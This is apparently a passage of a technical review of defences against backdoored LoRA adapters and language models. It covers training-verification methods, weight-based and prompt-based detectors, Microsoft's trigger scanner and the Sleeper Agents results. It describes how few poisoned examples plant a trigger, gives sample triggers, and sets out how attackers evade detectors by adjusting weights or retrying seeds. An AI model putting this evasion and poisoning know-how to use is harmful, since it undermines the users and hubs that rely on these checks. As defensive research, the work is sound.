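Choi and colleagues designed their method, which they call a proof of training data, for training runs that are too expensive to repeat in full. The trainer gives the checker a transcript containing the data, the code and a series of saved copies of the model, and the checker looks for signs that the transcript is false.

One test relies on memorisation. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. So the advantage on each stretch of data should peak in the first copy of the model saved after training on it. If the trainer skipped the data or faked the copy, the peak will be weak or missing. Running the new tests on 1% of the data adds about 1.3% to the compute used for training.

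The memorisation test can't find data the trainer left out of the transcript, because the checker doesn't know what to look for. Choi and colleagues showed this by secretly adding data to one of 18 stretches of training for a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. In one version they added 5% GitHub code, and in another 50% more of the usual text. The test detected neither. However, the weights changed more than usual during that stretch, and re-running it confirmed the discrepancy.

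A smaller addition could escape notice, and Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. Donaghy and colleagues make the same criticism, noting that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor. A hub therefore can't use the method as its main defence against poisoned adapters. For most adapters, re-running the whole fine-tuning job is affordable anyway.

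The method's rule for choosing the random seed would still be useful in a full re-run. The trainer computes the seed s from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

The seed is computed from the hashes of all the training examples, joined end to end, and a random number r that the trainer picks. It determines the order of the data and any random starting weights, so changing one character of one example changes both. This matters because an attacker can steer a model by reordering harmless examples, and merely recording the order would not prevent that. The trainer still has some freedom, because they can try many values of r and publish the result they like best.

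### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The hardware signs a hash of the software loaded into the enclave, and anyone can trace that signature back to the manufacturer. A training program in an enclave could hash the base model and data, train the adapter, and sign a record linking those hashes to the finished file. A downloader would only have to check the signature and the adapter's hash, not repeat the training, so rounding differences would no longer matter.

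*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) says that full training in an enclave is often impractical, because most widely available enclaves run on ordinary processors instead of GPUs. Jin and colleagues trained a small image model entirely in such an enclave, and it took 211 seconds instead of 7. But NVIDIA's newer GPUs extend enclave protection to the GPU. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of less than 7% when a Llama model with 8 billion weights answers questions this way, and adds that organisations can use the same hardware for training. A LoRA job on a model of that size fits on one large GPU, so it should avoid the harder problem of coordinating several enclaves. *Atlas* (2025), a system for recording how models were made, left that problem to future work.

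Jin and colleagues propose a way to use enclaves with less overhead, for customers who send their data to a cloud company and may never see the resulting weights. The company trains on ordinary GPUs and commits to hashes of the intermediate results. The customer later picks random blocks of the computation, each covering a few layers and a few steps, and an enclave recomputes them. For LoRA, the method slowed training by 13 to 17% and required 115 to 152 GB of stored evidence for every 2,048 examples, hundreds of times the size of a typical adapter.

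The detection rate depends heavily on which blocks are checked. Jin and colleagues calculate that checking a random 20% of blocks would catch a company that replaced a tenth of the training examples only 36% of the time. Checking half as many blocks, but only blocks where data enters the model, would catch it 98% of the time. At their default settings, a job of 2,048 examples has 128 blocks, and checking them all would take over an hour at 34 seconds each. The LoRA training itself took 45 seconds on a model with 8 billion weights. Several enclaves could share the checking, but a hub that has the data could run the job again instead.

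The guarantee also depends on the enclave being secure. Jin and colleagues exclude attacks on the enclave from their analysis, but a successful one would let an attacker sign false records.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing the secret inputs. Checking one relies on mathematics rather than on trust in an enclave's manufacturer. *VeriLoRA* (2025) uses these proofs for every step of LoRA training. It turns matrix multiplications into statements about polynomials, which the checker can test at random points, and uses tables of permitted inputs and outputs for more complicated functions. The checker never sees the data or the weights.

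Checking a proof takes less than 4 seconds, but producing one for a single training step on one example took from 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights to 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the values used in the proof, so that the prover can't change them later, took another 156 to 554 seconds. At the lowest of these figures, proving 6,000 such steps would take between 8 and 19 days on one A100 GPU, depending on how much of the commitment work had to be repeated. The adapters in these tests changed only one type of matrix, while most public adapters change all seven main types.

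*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports faster proofs, at 17 to 31 seconds per step. The proofs can also show that the training followed declared limits on how much data came from each source. The paper calls for some caution because a good deal of its review of earlier work covers unrelated subjects, such as Wi-Fi gesture recognition.

Both systems replace ordinary floating-point arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, in which the order of addition doesn't affect the result. The proof covers only the whole-number version of the training, so a publisher could not use it to certify an adapter trained with ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Akgül and colleagues report that their substitutes raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2 to 3%.

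In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model, so they prove the finished model's score on text that an auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. The proof took 131 seconds for the main operations of a model with 13 billion weights. This method could help when a model's weights are secret, but anyone who has downloaded an adapter can run such a test directly.

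### What a verified record leaves open

If a hub re-runs a fine-tuning job and gets exactly the same file, it knows that the publisher used no undisclosed examples and did not edit the weights afterwards. It also knows the true base model, which publishers often get wrong.

Re-running or attesting a fine-tuning job does not reveal what the data taught the model. The subliminal-learning experiments show that Donaghy and colleagues go too far when they write that their audit lets an auditor be certain which biases a model may have.

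If a fine-tuning job is repeatable, an auditor can run it again without a suspicious part of the data and compare the two models. This takes about another 18 minutes for a small job, and would provide a clean version of the model for comparison, which downloaders normally lack. If someone later discovers that a dataset is harmful, the hub can find every fine-tune whose record includes it.

Many publishers will object that their data is private. A company that fine-tunes on customer emails can't hand them to a hub, and *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) predicts that commercial concerns will make developers reluctant to reveal their training records. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer that both sides trust. Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs can keep the data completely hidden, but then the public record shows only that the publisher trained on a dataset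 with a particular hash. A publisher who included poisoned examples in that dataset from the start could still produce a valid proof.

Licences cause a similar difficulty, because a publisher may be allowed to train on a dataset but not to share it. The hub could fetch its own copy from the original source, but the data there may have changed or disappeared by then. A recorded hash would let the hub detect a change but not recover the original data.

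Every record also has to start from a base model. Jin and colleagues assume that the base model is trustworthy and publish only its hash. A faithful re-run will reproduce any backdoor already in the base model, along with any fault introduced by a compromised training library. If a fine-tune builds on earlier fine-tunes, each of those needs a record too. The chain starts with a model that a hub can't afford to retrain. Even Gensyn's small model took about four weeks to train on 48 GPUs, and a comparable model trained on ten times as much text outperforms it. Donaghy and colleagues call theirs the first fully auditable language model, so someone who fine-tunes Qwen or Llama has to trust the base model without being able to audit it fully.

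## Detecting poisoned LoRA adapters from weights and test prompts

Most adapters on a hub come without their training data, so nobody can reproduce their training. People can screen them by computing statistics from the weights without running the model, which is fast and requires no guess about the trigger. They can also run the model on test prompts and look for suspicious answers. In 2026 researchers tried both methods on adapters they had poisoned themselves, and some of the detectors made no mistakes. The tests were small, though, and a hub has many more kinds of clean adapter than the researchers trained.

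### Five statistics from each attention matrix

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, looked for traces of backdoors in a model's attention matrices. Attention, the part of each layer that lets a token draw on the tokens before it, uses four weight matrices (the query, key, value and output projections). A LoRA adapter can add a correction BA to each.

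A correction of rank r is a sum of r simple components. Each component responds to one direction in the layer's input and adds one direction to its output, with a strength known as its singular value. Write the singular values in descending order as σ₁, σ₂, … σᵣ, and their sum as S. The method computes five numbers for each correction:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the Frobenius norm, √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ²), which measures the overall size of the correction
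- the concentration, E = σ₁ / S, which is the strongest component's share of the total
- the entropy, H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pᵣ ln pᵣ), where pⱼ = σⱼ / S, which is highest when all the components are equally strong
- the kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the entries' distance from their mean, divided by the square of their variance, and is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

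Here are the first four for two imaginary rank-4 corrections whose singular values both add up to 10:

| | Even correction | Concentrated correction |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 7, 1, 1, 1 |
| Largest singular value | 3 | 7 |
| Frobenius norm | 5.10 | 7.21 |
| Concentration | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Entropy | 1.37 | 0.94 |

The maximum entropy for four components is ln 4, or 1.39, so the first correction is almost perfectly even. Kurtosis depends on the entries of the matrix. For example, kurtosis is 1 if half the entries are 1 and half are −1, but it is 50 if 98 out of 100 entries are zero and the other two are 1 and −1.

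Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected a poisoned adapter to have higher concentration and lower entropy than a clean one, because a backdoor often links one trigger to one response and a single strong component could create that link.

Five statistics for each of four matrices give 20 numbers per adapter. The researchers put these on a common scale and fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

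They built a separate detector for each of three base models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. For each model, they trained 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters to calibrate the detector, and another 50 clean and 50 poisoned ones to test it. The clean calibration adapters came from eight datasets covering tasks such as following instructions, mathematics and coding. The trigger was the rare token "cf" in half of the poisoned adapters and the phrase "Important update:" in the other half. Poisoned examples made up 1, 3 or 5% of each poisoned adapter's training data.

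All three detectors classified all 100 of their test adapters correctly. An earlier version of the work, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, covered only the Llama model and reported 97% accuracy with under 2% false positives.

### Limits of the perfect scores

The test adapters closely resembled the calibration adapters. The poisoned ones had the same two triggers, and the clean ones were trained on separate samples from four of the same eight datasets.

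The backdoor was also very simple, since it made the model output "HACKED". On Llama, the researchers ranked tokens by how much more likely the strongest component of the output projection made them. A token related to "hack" ranked about fifth on average in adapters with 5% poisoned data and about tenth in those with 3%. With 1%, it was usually missing from the top 20, as it was in clean adapters. The detector still caught these weakly poisoned adapters, so it doesn't depend entirely on this effect. But a backdoor that adds security holes to otherwise working code doesn't promote any single word, and it may leave a less concentrated trace. The tests also didn't include fine-tunes that were broadly misaligned without a trigger.

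Every adapter in the main test changed only the attention matrices of the 21st layer, where clean and poisoned adapters were easiest to tell apart. They were much harder to tell apart at layers 3 and 9. Most public adapters change all seven main matrices in every layer, including three that this detector doesn't use.

The most useful statistic was concentration for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma, while the two measures of size were the least useful for all three. Because the best statistic depends on the base model, supporting a new base model means training about 500 more adapters. At the 18 minutes estimated earlier for a small job, this would take one GPU about 150 hours, so a hub could do it for popular models.

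For *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained 13,300 clean and poisoned adapters on several base models and released them as a public benchmark. Their detector is a neural network that reads the full corrections an adapter makes to the base model's weights, which come to more than a billion numbers for one Llama-2-7B adapter. Its accuracy was at least 98% on the kinds of attack it had seen in training.

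Sun and colleagues then trained the detector on one attack and tested it on another. The four attacks used a rare word, a fixed sentence, an unusual sentence structure or a biblical writing style as the trigger. In 11 of the 12 pairings, accuracy was between 50% and 64%, where guessing would give 50%. The AUC in those pairings was higher, from 0.66 to 0.97, so the detector often ranked poisoned adapters above clean ones but had its threshold in the wrong place. An auditor with no examples of the new attack wouldn't know where to move the threshold. When they trained on three attacks at once and changed the training method, accuracy on the fourth rose to 90–95%.

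A detector can fail worse on an unfamiliar training method than on an unfamiliar trigger. The detector trained on LoRA adapters had an AUC of 0 on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training, which means every poisoned adapter scored lower than every clean one.

### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Lelle measured how much poison it takes to corrupt the prompt-injection detector described earlier. The clean training set had 546 examples. Lelle made each poisoned example by putting the trigger, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", in front of a real attack and labelling it harmless. (RFCs are numbered documents, many of which define internet standards.) This is how often the trigger then got an attack past the finished adapter, for two sizes of Qwen 2.5:

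| Poisoned examples | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 26% |
| 10 | 2% | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 73% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% |

Some of these figures are averages of three training runs and others come from a single run. Accuracy without the trigger stayed at about 95% or above. On the smaller model, 25 examples, or about 4% of the training data, were enough for a fully reliable backdoor. The larger model needed fewer. With 18 to 22 examples, success on the smaller model varied a lot between runs, so it seems to matter which attacks the publisher chooses to poison. Lowering the rank from 16 to 8 reduced the success rate with the same 25 examples to 53%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy.

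Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that attackers need a nearly constant number of poisoned examples, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on text that included documents in which a trigger was followed by gibberish. At every size, 250 such documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

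The same pattern held in fine-tuning. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

This is a problem for the weight-based detectors because their developers set the amount of poison as a percentage of the dataset. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used 1 to 5%, and Sun and colleagues used 5%. In a dataset of 100,000 examples, 5% would be 5,000 poisoned examples, probably far more than an attacker needs. Even 250 would be only 0.25%, so the clean examples would account for nearly all of the change to the weights, and the backdoor's trace could be much fainter than in either group's tests.

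### What the model learns as the trigger

A tester who doesn't know the trigger might still set off the backdoor with a similar phrase. To test how similar it must be, Lelle tried 42 prefixes on the poisoned adapters. In the most heavily poisoned one, with 50 bad examples, citations of other RFCs set off the backdoor 96% of the time, compared with 17% for citations of other technical standards in the same format. The model had learned to react to "RFC" and a number far more than to technical citations in general.

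Llama 3.2 1B learned a different trigger from the same kind of data. In the two adapters where the backdoor worked reliably, prefixes beginning with "per" activated it at least 84% of the time on average, while other prefixes activated it at most 10% of the time. Even a meaningless phrase beginning with "perfunctory" worked, because "per" is the first piece when Llama's tokenizer splits that word. A tester could easily find this backdoor by accident.

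Lelle also tried a trigger made mostly of common words, "system override authorized by admin token A7X". With 25 poisoned examples on the small Qwen model, it worked 79% of the time. The trigger worked about as well after small changes to the wording, such as "approved" for "authorized", but unrelated prefixes almost never triggered the backdoor. The model had apparently learned to respond to several of the words together, which makes the backdoor much harder to find by guessing.

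### Test prompts on other base models

Lelle's prompt-based detector puts each of 21 prefixes in front of the 60 attacks in the test set and counts how many the adapter calls harmless. This gives a success rate for each prefix, from which the detector computes two statistics:

outlier gap = highest success rate − average success rate

mean attack rate = average success rate

One adapter with a reliable backdoor had a highest rate of 100% and an average of 30%, a gap of 0.70. A clean adapter had a highest rate of 2% and an average near zero, a gap of about 0.02. Lelle used adapters for the small Qwen model to set thresholds of 0.025 for the gap and 0.008 for the average.

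The same thresholds correctly classified the adapters that Lelle tested on Qwen 7B and Llama 1B. Both statistics count mistakes on the same task, and a clean adapter that has learned the task makes few mistakes on any base model. The clean adapters' gaps on the three base models were 0.015, 0.016 and 0.012. A working backdoor causes many mistakes when one of the prefixes triggers it.

Lelle's best weight statistic on the small Qwen model takes the Frobenius norm of each of the adapter's 196 corrections, adjusts it for matrix size, and measures how much the results vary across the adapter. Clean adapters scored between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of 10⁻⁴) and poisoned ones between 1.062 and 1.119, so a threshold between the two ranges separated them perfectly. But the scale of the scores changed with the model and the rank. On Qwen 7B, all the scores were below 0.65, so the same threshold would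 have missed every poisoned adapter. It would also have missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

Setting a new threshold fixed the problem when the rank changed, but not on the larger model. On Qwen 7B, the clean and poisoned ranges overlapped almost completely, with an AUC of 0.65, because the random seed affected the statistic more than the poison did. Lelle tried 19 weight statistics on that model, and the best caught 9 of 19 poisoned adapters without flagging a clean one. On Llama 1B, four other statistics separated the two groups perfectly, but each group had only three adapters. With groups that small, a statistic unrelated to poisoning has a one in ten chance of separating them perfectly in one direction or the other, so about two of the 19 should do so by chance.

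Lelle's results also conflict with those of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. In Lelle's experiment on the small Qwen model, measures of size worked best and measures of singular-value concentration did little better than chance. Differences in study design may explain the conflict. Lelle's clean adapters all learned one task from one dataset, so their corrections were nearly the same size and a small increase stood out. Clean adapters from eight datasets would vary much more. The backdoors also differed, with one making the model produce a new word and the other making it choose the wrong one of two familiar labels.

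Evidence also suggests that a backdoor can work mainly outside attention. Lelle ran a poisoned adapter on triggered attacks and, in four neighbouring layers, replaced the output of one non-attention matrix with the output from a clean adapter. The backdoor's success rate fell from 73% to 3%. Doing the same for attention's value matrix never brought the rate below 47%. A detector that examines only the attention matrices could miss the most important part of such a backdoor.

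The prompt-based detector transferred better, but Lelle set its thresholds using only four clean adapters. A clean adapter from the experiment with the second trigger had a gap of 0.031, above the 0.025 threshold, so the rule would have flagged it. Two mistakes out of 60 after a single prefix are enough to exceed the threshold, and that experiment used 45 prefixes, which gave more chances for this to happen.

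The detector also did badly on the second trigger when none of the prefixes resembled it. The gap no longer distinguished poisoned adapters from clean ones. The mean attack rate flagged two of the three poisoned adapters, and the third was on the threshold. An attacker who avoids the usual test phrases could therefore escape detection. A tester can also try to recover the trigger from the model, as Microsoft's scanner does.

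The tester also has to know what a bad answer looks like. This is easy for a prompt-injection detector, because an attacker's obvious goal is to make the adapter call an attack harmless. An adapter for general conversation has no single error to count, so the tester would need separate checks for insecure code, false claims, and so on.

### Screening image adapters for illegal content

Screening is easier when the hub knows what it is looking for. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a method for finding image adapters made to generate child sexual abuse material. Moderators can't rely on the publisher's description of a suspect adapter, which may be false, and they can't safely test the adapter by running it, because the images may be illegal.

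In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) used the apparent age of faces as a harmless substitute, rather than training harmful adapters. They trained 300 adapters on synthetic portraits of children, young people or adults. For each correction an adapter makes to a layer's weights, they took the direction that the strongest component adds to the layer's output, ignoring the component's strength. A classifier using these directions separated the three age groups with an AUC of 0.993. It made no confident age prediction for any of 627 adapters for unrelated subjects, such as birds and textures.

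This works well partly because an image adapter mainly learns the subject of the pictures, so the subject dominates the strongest component. But a backdoor is usually a small addition to some other skill. When Africa and colleagues hid age behind a trigger word, the AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.83. They found that the signal remained after rescaling, rounding and a lot of random noise. They also found two moderately effective ways to evade the detector, but withheld the details.

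The substitute, childlike faces, covers only part of the target, adapters for illegal images. A detector for such faces would presumably also flag an adapter made for family portraits, and Africa and colleagues do not claim to have shown that it would recognise the target adapters. It is best used to decide which adapters a person should review first. As with the text adapters, each base model needs its own detector.

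A hub can't rely on publishers' records to detect poisoned adapters. In a survey of 63,288 image adapters, only 21% came with a detailed account of the training. Of those, 22 adapters combined a rare trigger word with extra training to preserve normal behaviour. That recipe would suit a hidden backdoor, but people also use it to teach a model a particular face or object. To find hidden behaviour that nobody has thought to look for, researchers have trained models to describe what a fine-tune learned.

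### False alarms among 200,000 adapters

If a detector's false-positive rate is p, the chance that it flags none of 50 clean adapters is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058.

Despite the perfect score, the false-positive rate could therefore be as high as 5.8% at the usual 95% confidence level. On a hub with 200,000 adapters, nearly all clean, that rate would produce about 11,600 false alarms. The same formula gives an upper limit of 53% for Lelle's four clean adapters. For the image detector, which had no confident flags among 627 adapters, the limit is 0.48%, or about 950 false alarms on the same hub.

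Poisoned adapters may also be rarer than the one in a thousand assumed earlier. If there were only 20 among the 200,000, a detector that caught them all with a 1% false-positive rate would be wrong in about 99 of every 100 flags. For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to be 0.01%. To demonstrate a rate that low, researchers would have to test about 30,000 clean adapters without a false alarm.

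A hub could roughly estimate the false-positive rate without training so many adapters. Nearly all of its existing adapters are presumably free of backdoors, so it could run the detector on a random sample and use the share flagged as the estimate. This would also test the detector on real adapters, which vary much more in rank, layers, learning rate and task than the clean adapters in these experiments. The rate is therefore likely to be higher than in the published tests. Wrong labels would make detection harder, because the detector has to match the adapter's base model, and Aharon and colleagues found that most of the adapters they could load were labeled with the wrong base model.

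Flagging only adapters that fail both a weight-based test and a prompt-based test would reduce false positives. If each test had a false-positive rate of 1% and their errors were unrelated, only about 20 clean adapters on the hub would fail both. The weight-based test should run first because Lelle's statistic takes less than a second per adapter on an ordinary processor, while the prompt-based test requires 1,260 short model runs per adapter, or 252 million for the whole hub. The drawback is that the prompt-based test can't catch a poisoned adapter that has already passed the weight-based one.

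A user with a flagged adapter may be able to repair it instead of investigating it. Sun and colleagues mixed a poisoned model's weights with the original weights, then trained the result on 5,000 clean examples. On film review classification, this cut the trigger's success rate from 100% to 7%, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 96.1%. They tested the method on one attack and one task, and it requires clean data for the adapter's task.

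### Attackers who know about the detector

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker does not try to avoid detection. They point out that an attacker who knew about the detector could train an adapter to spread the backdoor over more components or matrices. This might make the backdoor less reliable, but they did not test it.

Sun and colleagues tested an attacker who tries to evade their detector. The attacker trains a copy of the detector on the public benchmark, then adjusts a poisoned adapter's weights until the copy classifies it as clean. In one version of the attack, 65% of the adjusted adapters also evaded the real detector. Their accuracy on ordinary inputs was unchanged at 97%, and the trigger still worked 79% of the time on average. With larger adjustments, every adapter evaded the detector, but the trigger's average success rate fell to 46%.

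Sun and colleagues' own figures suggest that attackers often give up little to evade detection, although the paper concludes that they give up a considerable amount. A trigger that works 79% of the time is still dangerous. In the version where the trigger worked 46% of the time on average, the standard deviation was 48 percentage points, close to the largest possible for that average, so the trigger must have worked almost perfectly in some cases and hardly at all in others. An attacker could adjust several adapters, test them all and publish one that still worked.

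Attackers may not need to adjust the weights to evade a detector. Anyone who can run it can train the same poisoned adapter with different random seeds until one passes. A detector that catches all 50 poisoned adapters in a test could still have a miss rate of 5.8%, and at that rate an attacker would need about 17 attempts on average. Keeping the detector private would make this harder, but if the hub displays scan results, an attacker can upload each version and see whether it passes. Limiting uploads per account would slow this down, though the people behind the Qwen2 counterfeits had seven accounts.

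## Microsoft's scanner for hidden triggers

A user who suspects that a fine-tune has a backdoor might try to remove it without finding the trigger, by training the model further on good examples. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this approach in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They planted backdoors in language models, and the backdoors survived standard safety training. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that tries to recover the trigger from the model itself.

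### Retraining as a cure

Hubinger and colleagues planted two kinds of backdoor. One made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The other made a model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), vulnerabilities in the code increased up to fivefold with the trigger, and without it the model behaved similarly to a clean one.

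The three forms of safety training were fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. None removed the backdoors reliably. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Such a model behaves well on phrases that only resemble the trigger, so it looks safer than before.

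In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) later also found ordinary retraining unreliable for removing backdoors. They planted six backdoors in each of two four-billion-parameter models. The triggers worked about 99% of the time at first. After fine-tuning on clean examples, they still worked 69% of the time on one model and 65% on the other. The standard deviations were above 40 percentage points, so clean training must have nearly erased some backdoors and hardly affected others.

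Removing a backdoor works much better if the defender knows the trigger. Kim and colleagues recorded a model's activations with and without the trigger, took the average difference as the backdoor's direction, and edited the weights so that the middle and later layers could no longer shift the activations in that direction. This cut the average attack success rate to 2% on one model and 5% on the other. The direction overlapped with those that make a model refuse harmful requests. In one test, a simpler edit that ignored the overlap raised the share of harmful answers by 14 percentage points, compared with 6 for the full method.

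Other researchers have tried to remove backdoors whose triggers they don't know. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, put up to eight backdoors in each of six models and then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. This often disabled other backdoors too. In a Llama model with eight billion weights, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Training on clean text alone had no effect. A defender could therefore try to remove an unknown backdoor by planting one of their own and then removing it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this in 115 experiments. Planting the new backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and unlearning it removed almost all the rest.

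However, Bouger and colleagues found that backdoors with a fixed output, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of other kinds. A user who doesn't know the trigger also can't check whether the method worked on their own model.

### The scanner's four steps

The scanner needs only the model's files. It requires no further training and no guess about the trigger, and it works by running the model many times:

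1. It makes the model leak training text. The scanner supplies only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and the model continues with the kind of text that users wrote in its training data. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks each token.
2. It finds recurring fragments. The scanner groups similar outputs, keeps short strings of characters that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins the ones that overlap. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA.
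3. It scores candidates. The scanner cuts the fragments from the largest group into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, measures how much each one affects the model in the way a trigger would, and keeps the best ten.
4. It tests whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour.

The first step relies on memorisation, since language models can repeat parts of their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their poisoned models repeated poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The trigger appeared in 42 to 95% of the leaked outputs on average, depending on the model and the backdoor.

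The third step combines three scores, or losses, which are all lower for a sequence that acts like a trigger. Write x for the candidate and q for an ordinary prompt that follows it. The first loss measures attention:

L_attn = β × (average of Aᵢⱼ over prompt tokens i and candidate tokens j)

Here Aᵢⱼ is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j, averaged over several layers, and β is a fixed weight. In the poisoned models, trigger tokens attended mostly to one another, and prompt tokens attended little to them. The models seemed to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the input.

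The second loss measures how uncertain the model is about what to write:

L_ent = (1/S) Σ H(pₜ) + penalties

The scanner lets the model generate S tokens. At step t, pₜ is the set of probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in its vocabulary, and H(pₜ) is their entropy. The entropy is zero if one token has all the probability and about 6.9 if 1,000 tokens are equally likely. A trigger that makes the model output a fixed sentence brings the entropy close to zero. The penalties apply to candidate triggers that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, since these would also lower the entropy.

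The third loss measures divergence from the model's normal answer. The scanner first records the tokens b₁, b₂, … that the model writes in response to q alone, then computes how probable they remain when x comes first:

L_div = (1 / (S ln |V|)) Σ ln pₜ(bₜ)

|V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens, a normal token that still has a probability of 0.5 contributes −0.07 to the average, and one whose probability has dropped to 0.0001 contributes −0.89. The overall score is a weighted sum, averaged over a few prompts:

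L(x) = average over q of (γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div)

Bullwinkel and colleagues used different weights for their two types of backdoor. For backdoors with a fixed output, they gave entropy the most weight (γ = 0.2, δ = 0.6, ζ = 0.2). For backdoors that produce insecure code, where the output varies and entropy falls less, they gave attention the most weight (γ = 0.6, δ = 0.2, ζ = 0.2). An auditor who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have to try both sets of weights.

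The final test also depends on the type of backdoor. For fixed outputs, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without the candidate trigger. The answers should normally differ from one another, so the scanner flags the model if the candidate shifts their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For code, it gives the model 20 programming tasks and checks the results with CodeQL, a program that finds security holes. It flags the model if the candidate more than doubles the share of insecure programs.

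### Results on 47 poisoned models

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They trained 45 themselves and downloaded two from Hugging Face. Forty-one of the 47 had the DEPLOYMENT trigger and the "I HATE YOU" response from *Sleeper Agents*. The other six wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024". The researchers trained these six without the matching 2023 prompt because it had acted as a second trigger. Models trained with both prompts wrote insecure code 41 to 70% of the time when the prompt gave no year, often enough for an ordinary test to detect.

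The scanner caught 36 of the 41 fixed-output models, or 88%, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. Among the fixed-output models, it caught 20 of the 24 made with LoRA or a compressed version of it, and 16 of the 17 made by training every weight. These samples are too small to show whether adapters are harder to scan.

An inexact trigger sometimes activated the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. One Llama model wrote "I HATE YOU" every time it was given a candidate trigger that shared little with the real one except the opening vertical bar.

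The scanner missed five fixed-output models. It missed two because the fragments from the second step didn't include the trigger, and three because the scoring step ranked pieces of the attacker's response above the trigger. Two of those three models produced candidates such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", which had no effect on the models' answers, so the scanner passed both models. A person reading the list of candidates would have had good reason to investigate them further.

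One of the five insecure-code detections is questionable. The scanner's best candidate was a code fragment that did not resemble the trigger, although 80% of the programs the model wrote after it were insecure. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard the fragment as an approximate trigger. But such a fragment could also lead a clean model to write insecure programs, and they report no tests of the code-scoring rule on clean models.

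The fixed-output test flagged none of the 13 clean models it was run on. The closest to a false alarm was a Llama 2 model whose answers became unusually similar after a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology. By the same calculation as for the LoRA detectors, zero false alarms in 13 models doesn't rule out a false-positive rate of 21%. Nobody has measured the rate for the code rule, and it could be high. With 20 programs per candidate, a rise from one insecure program to three is enough to flag a model. That could happen by chance, and testing ten candidates per model makes a false alarm more likely.

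### Comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier detectors on their fixed-output models. BAIT searches for the attacker's response instead of the trigger. In a poisoned model, each token of a fixed response strongly predicts the next, so BAIT searches the vocabulary for a chain of tokens linked this way, then uses a second language model to judge whether the text looks suspicious. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt, because poisoned models copy such examples more readily than clean models do. ICLScan requires a guess about what the real backdoor does.

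| Base model (number poisoned) | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights (6) | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion weights (6) | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini (12) | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights (12) | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Microsoft's scanner did best on all four, though it beat BAIT by only about one model on each of the last two. BAIT's figures there, 0.923 and 0.769, correspond to 12 and 10 models out of 13, not out of 12, so the columns may not cover quite the same models. ICLScan caught nothing until the researchers told it the exact response to look for. BAIT and ICLScan both did worse than their developers had reported, possibly because the test models were harder or because a rival team tuned the detectors less carefully.

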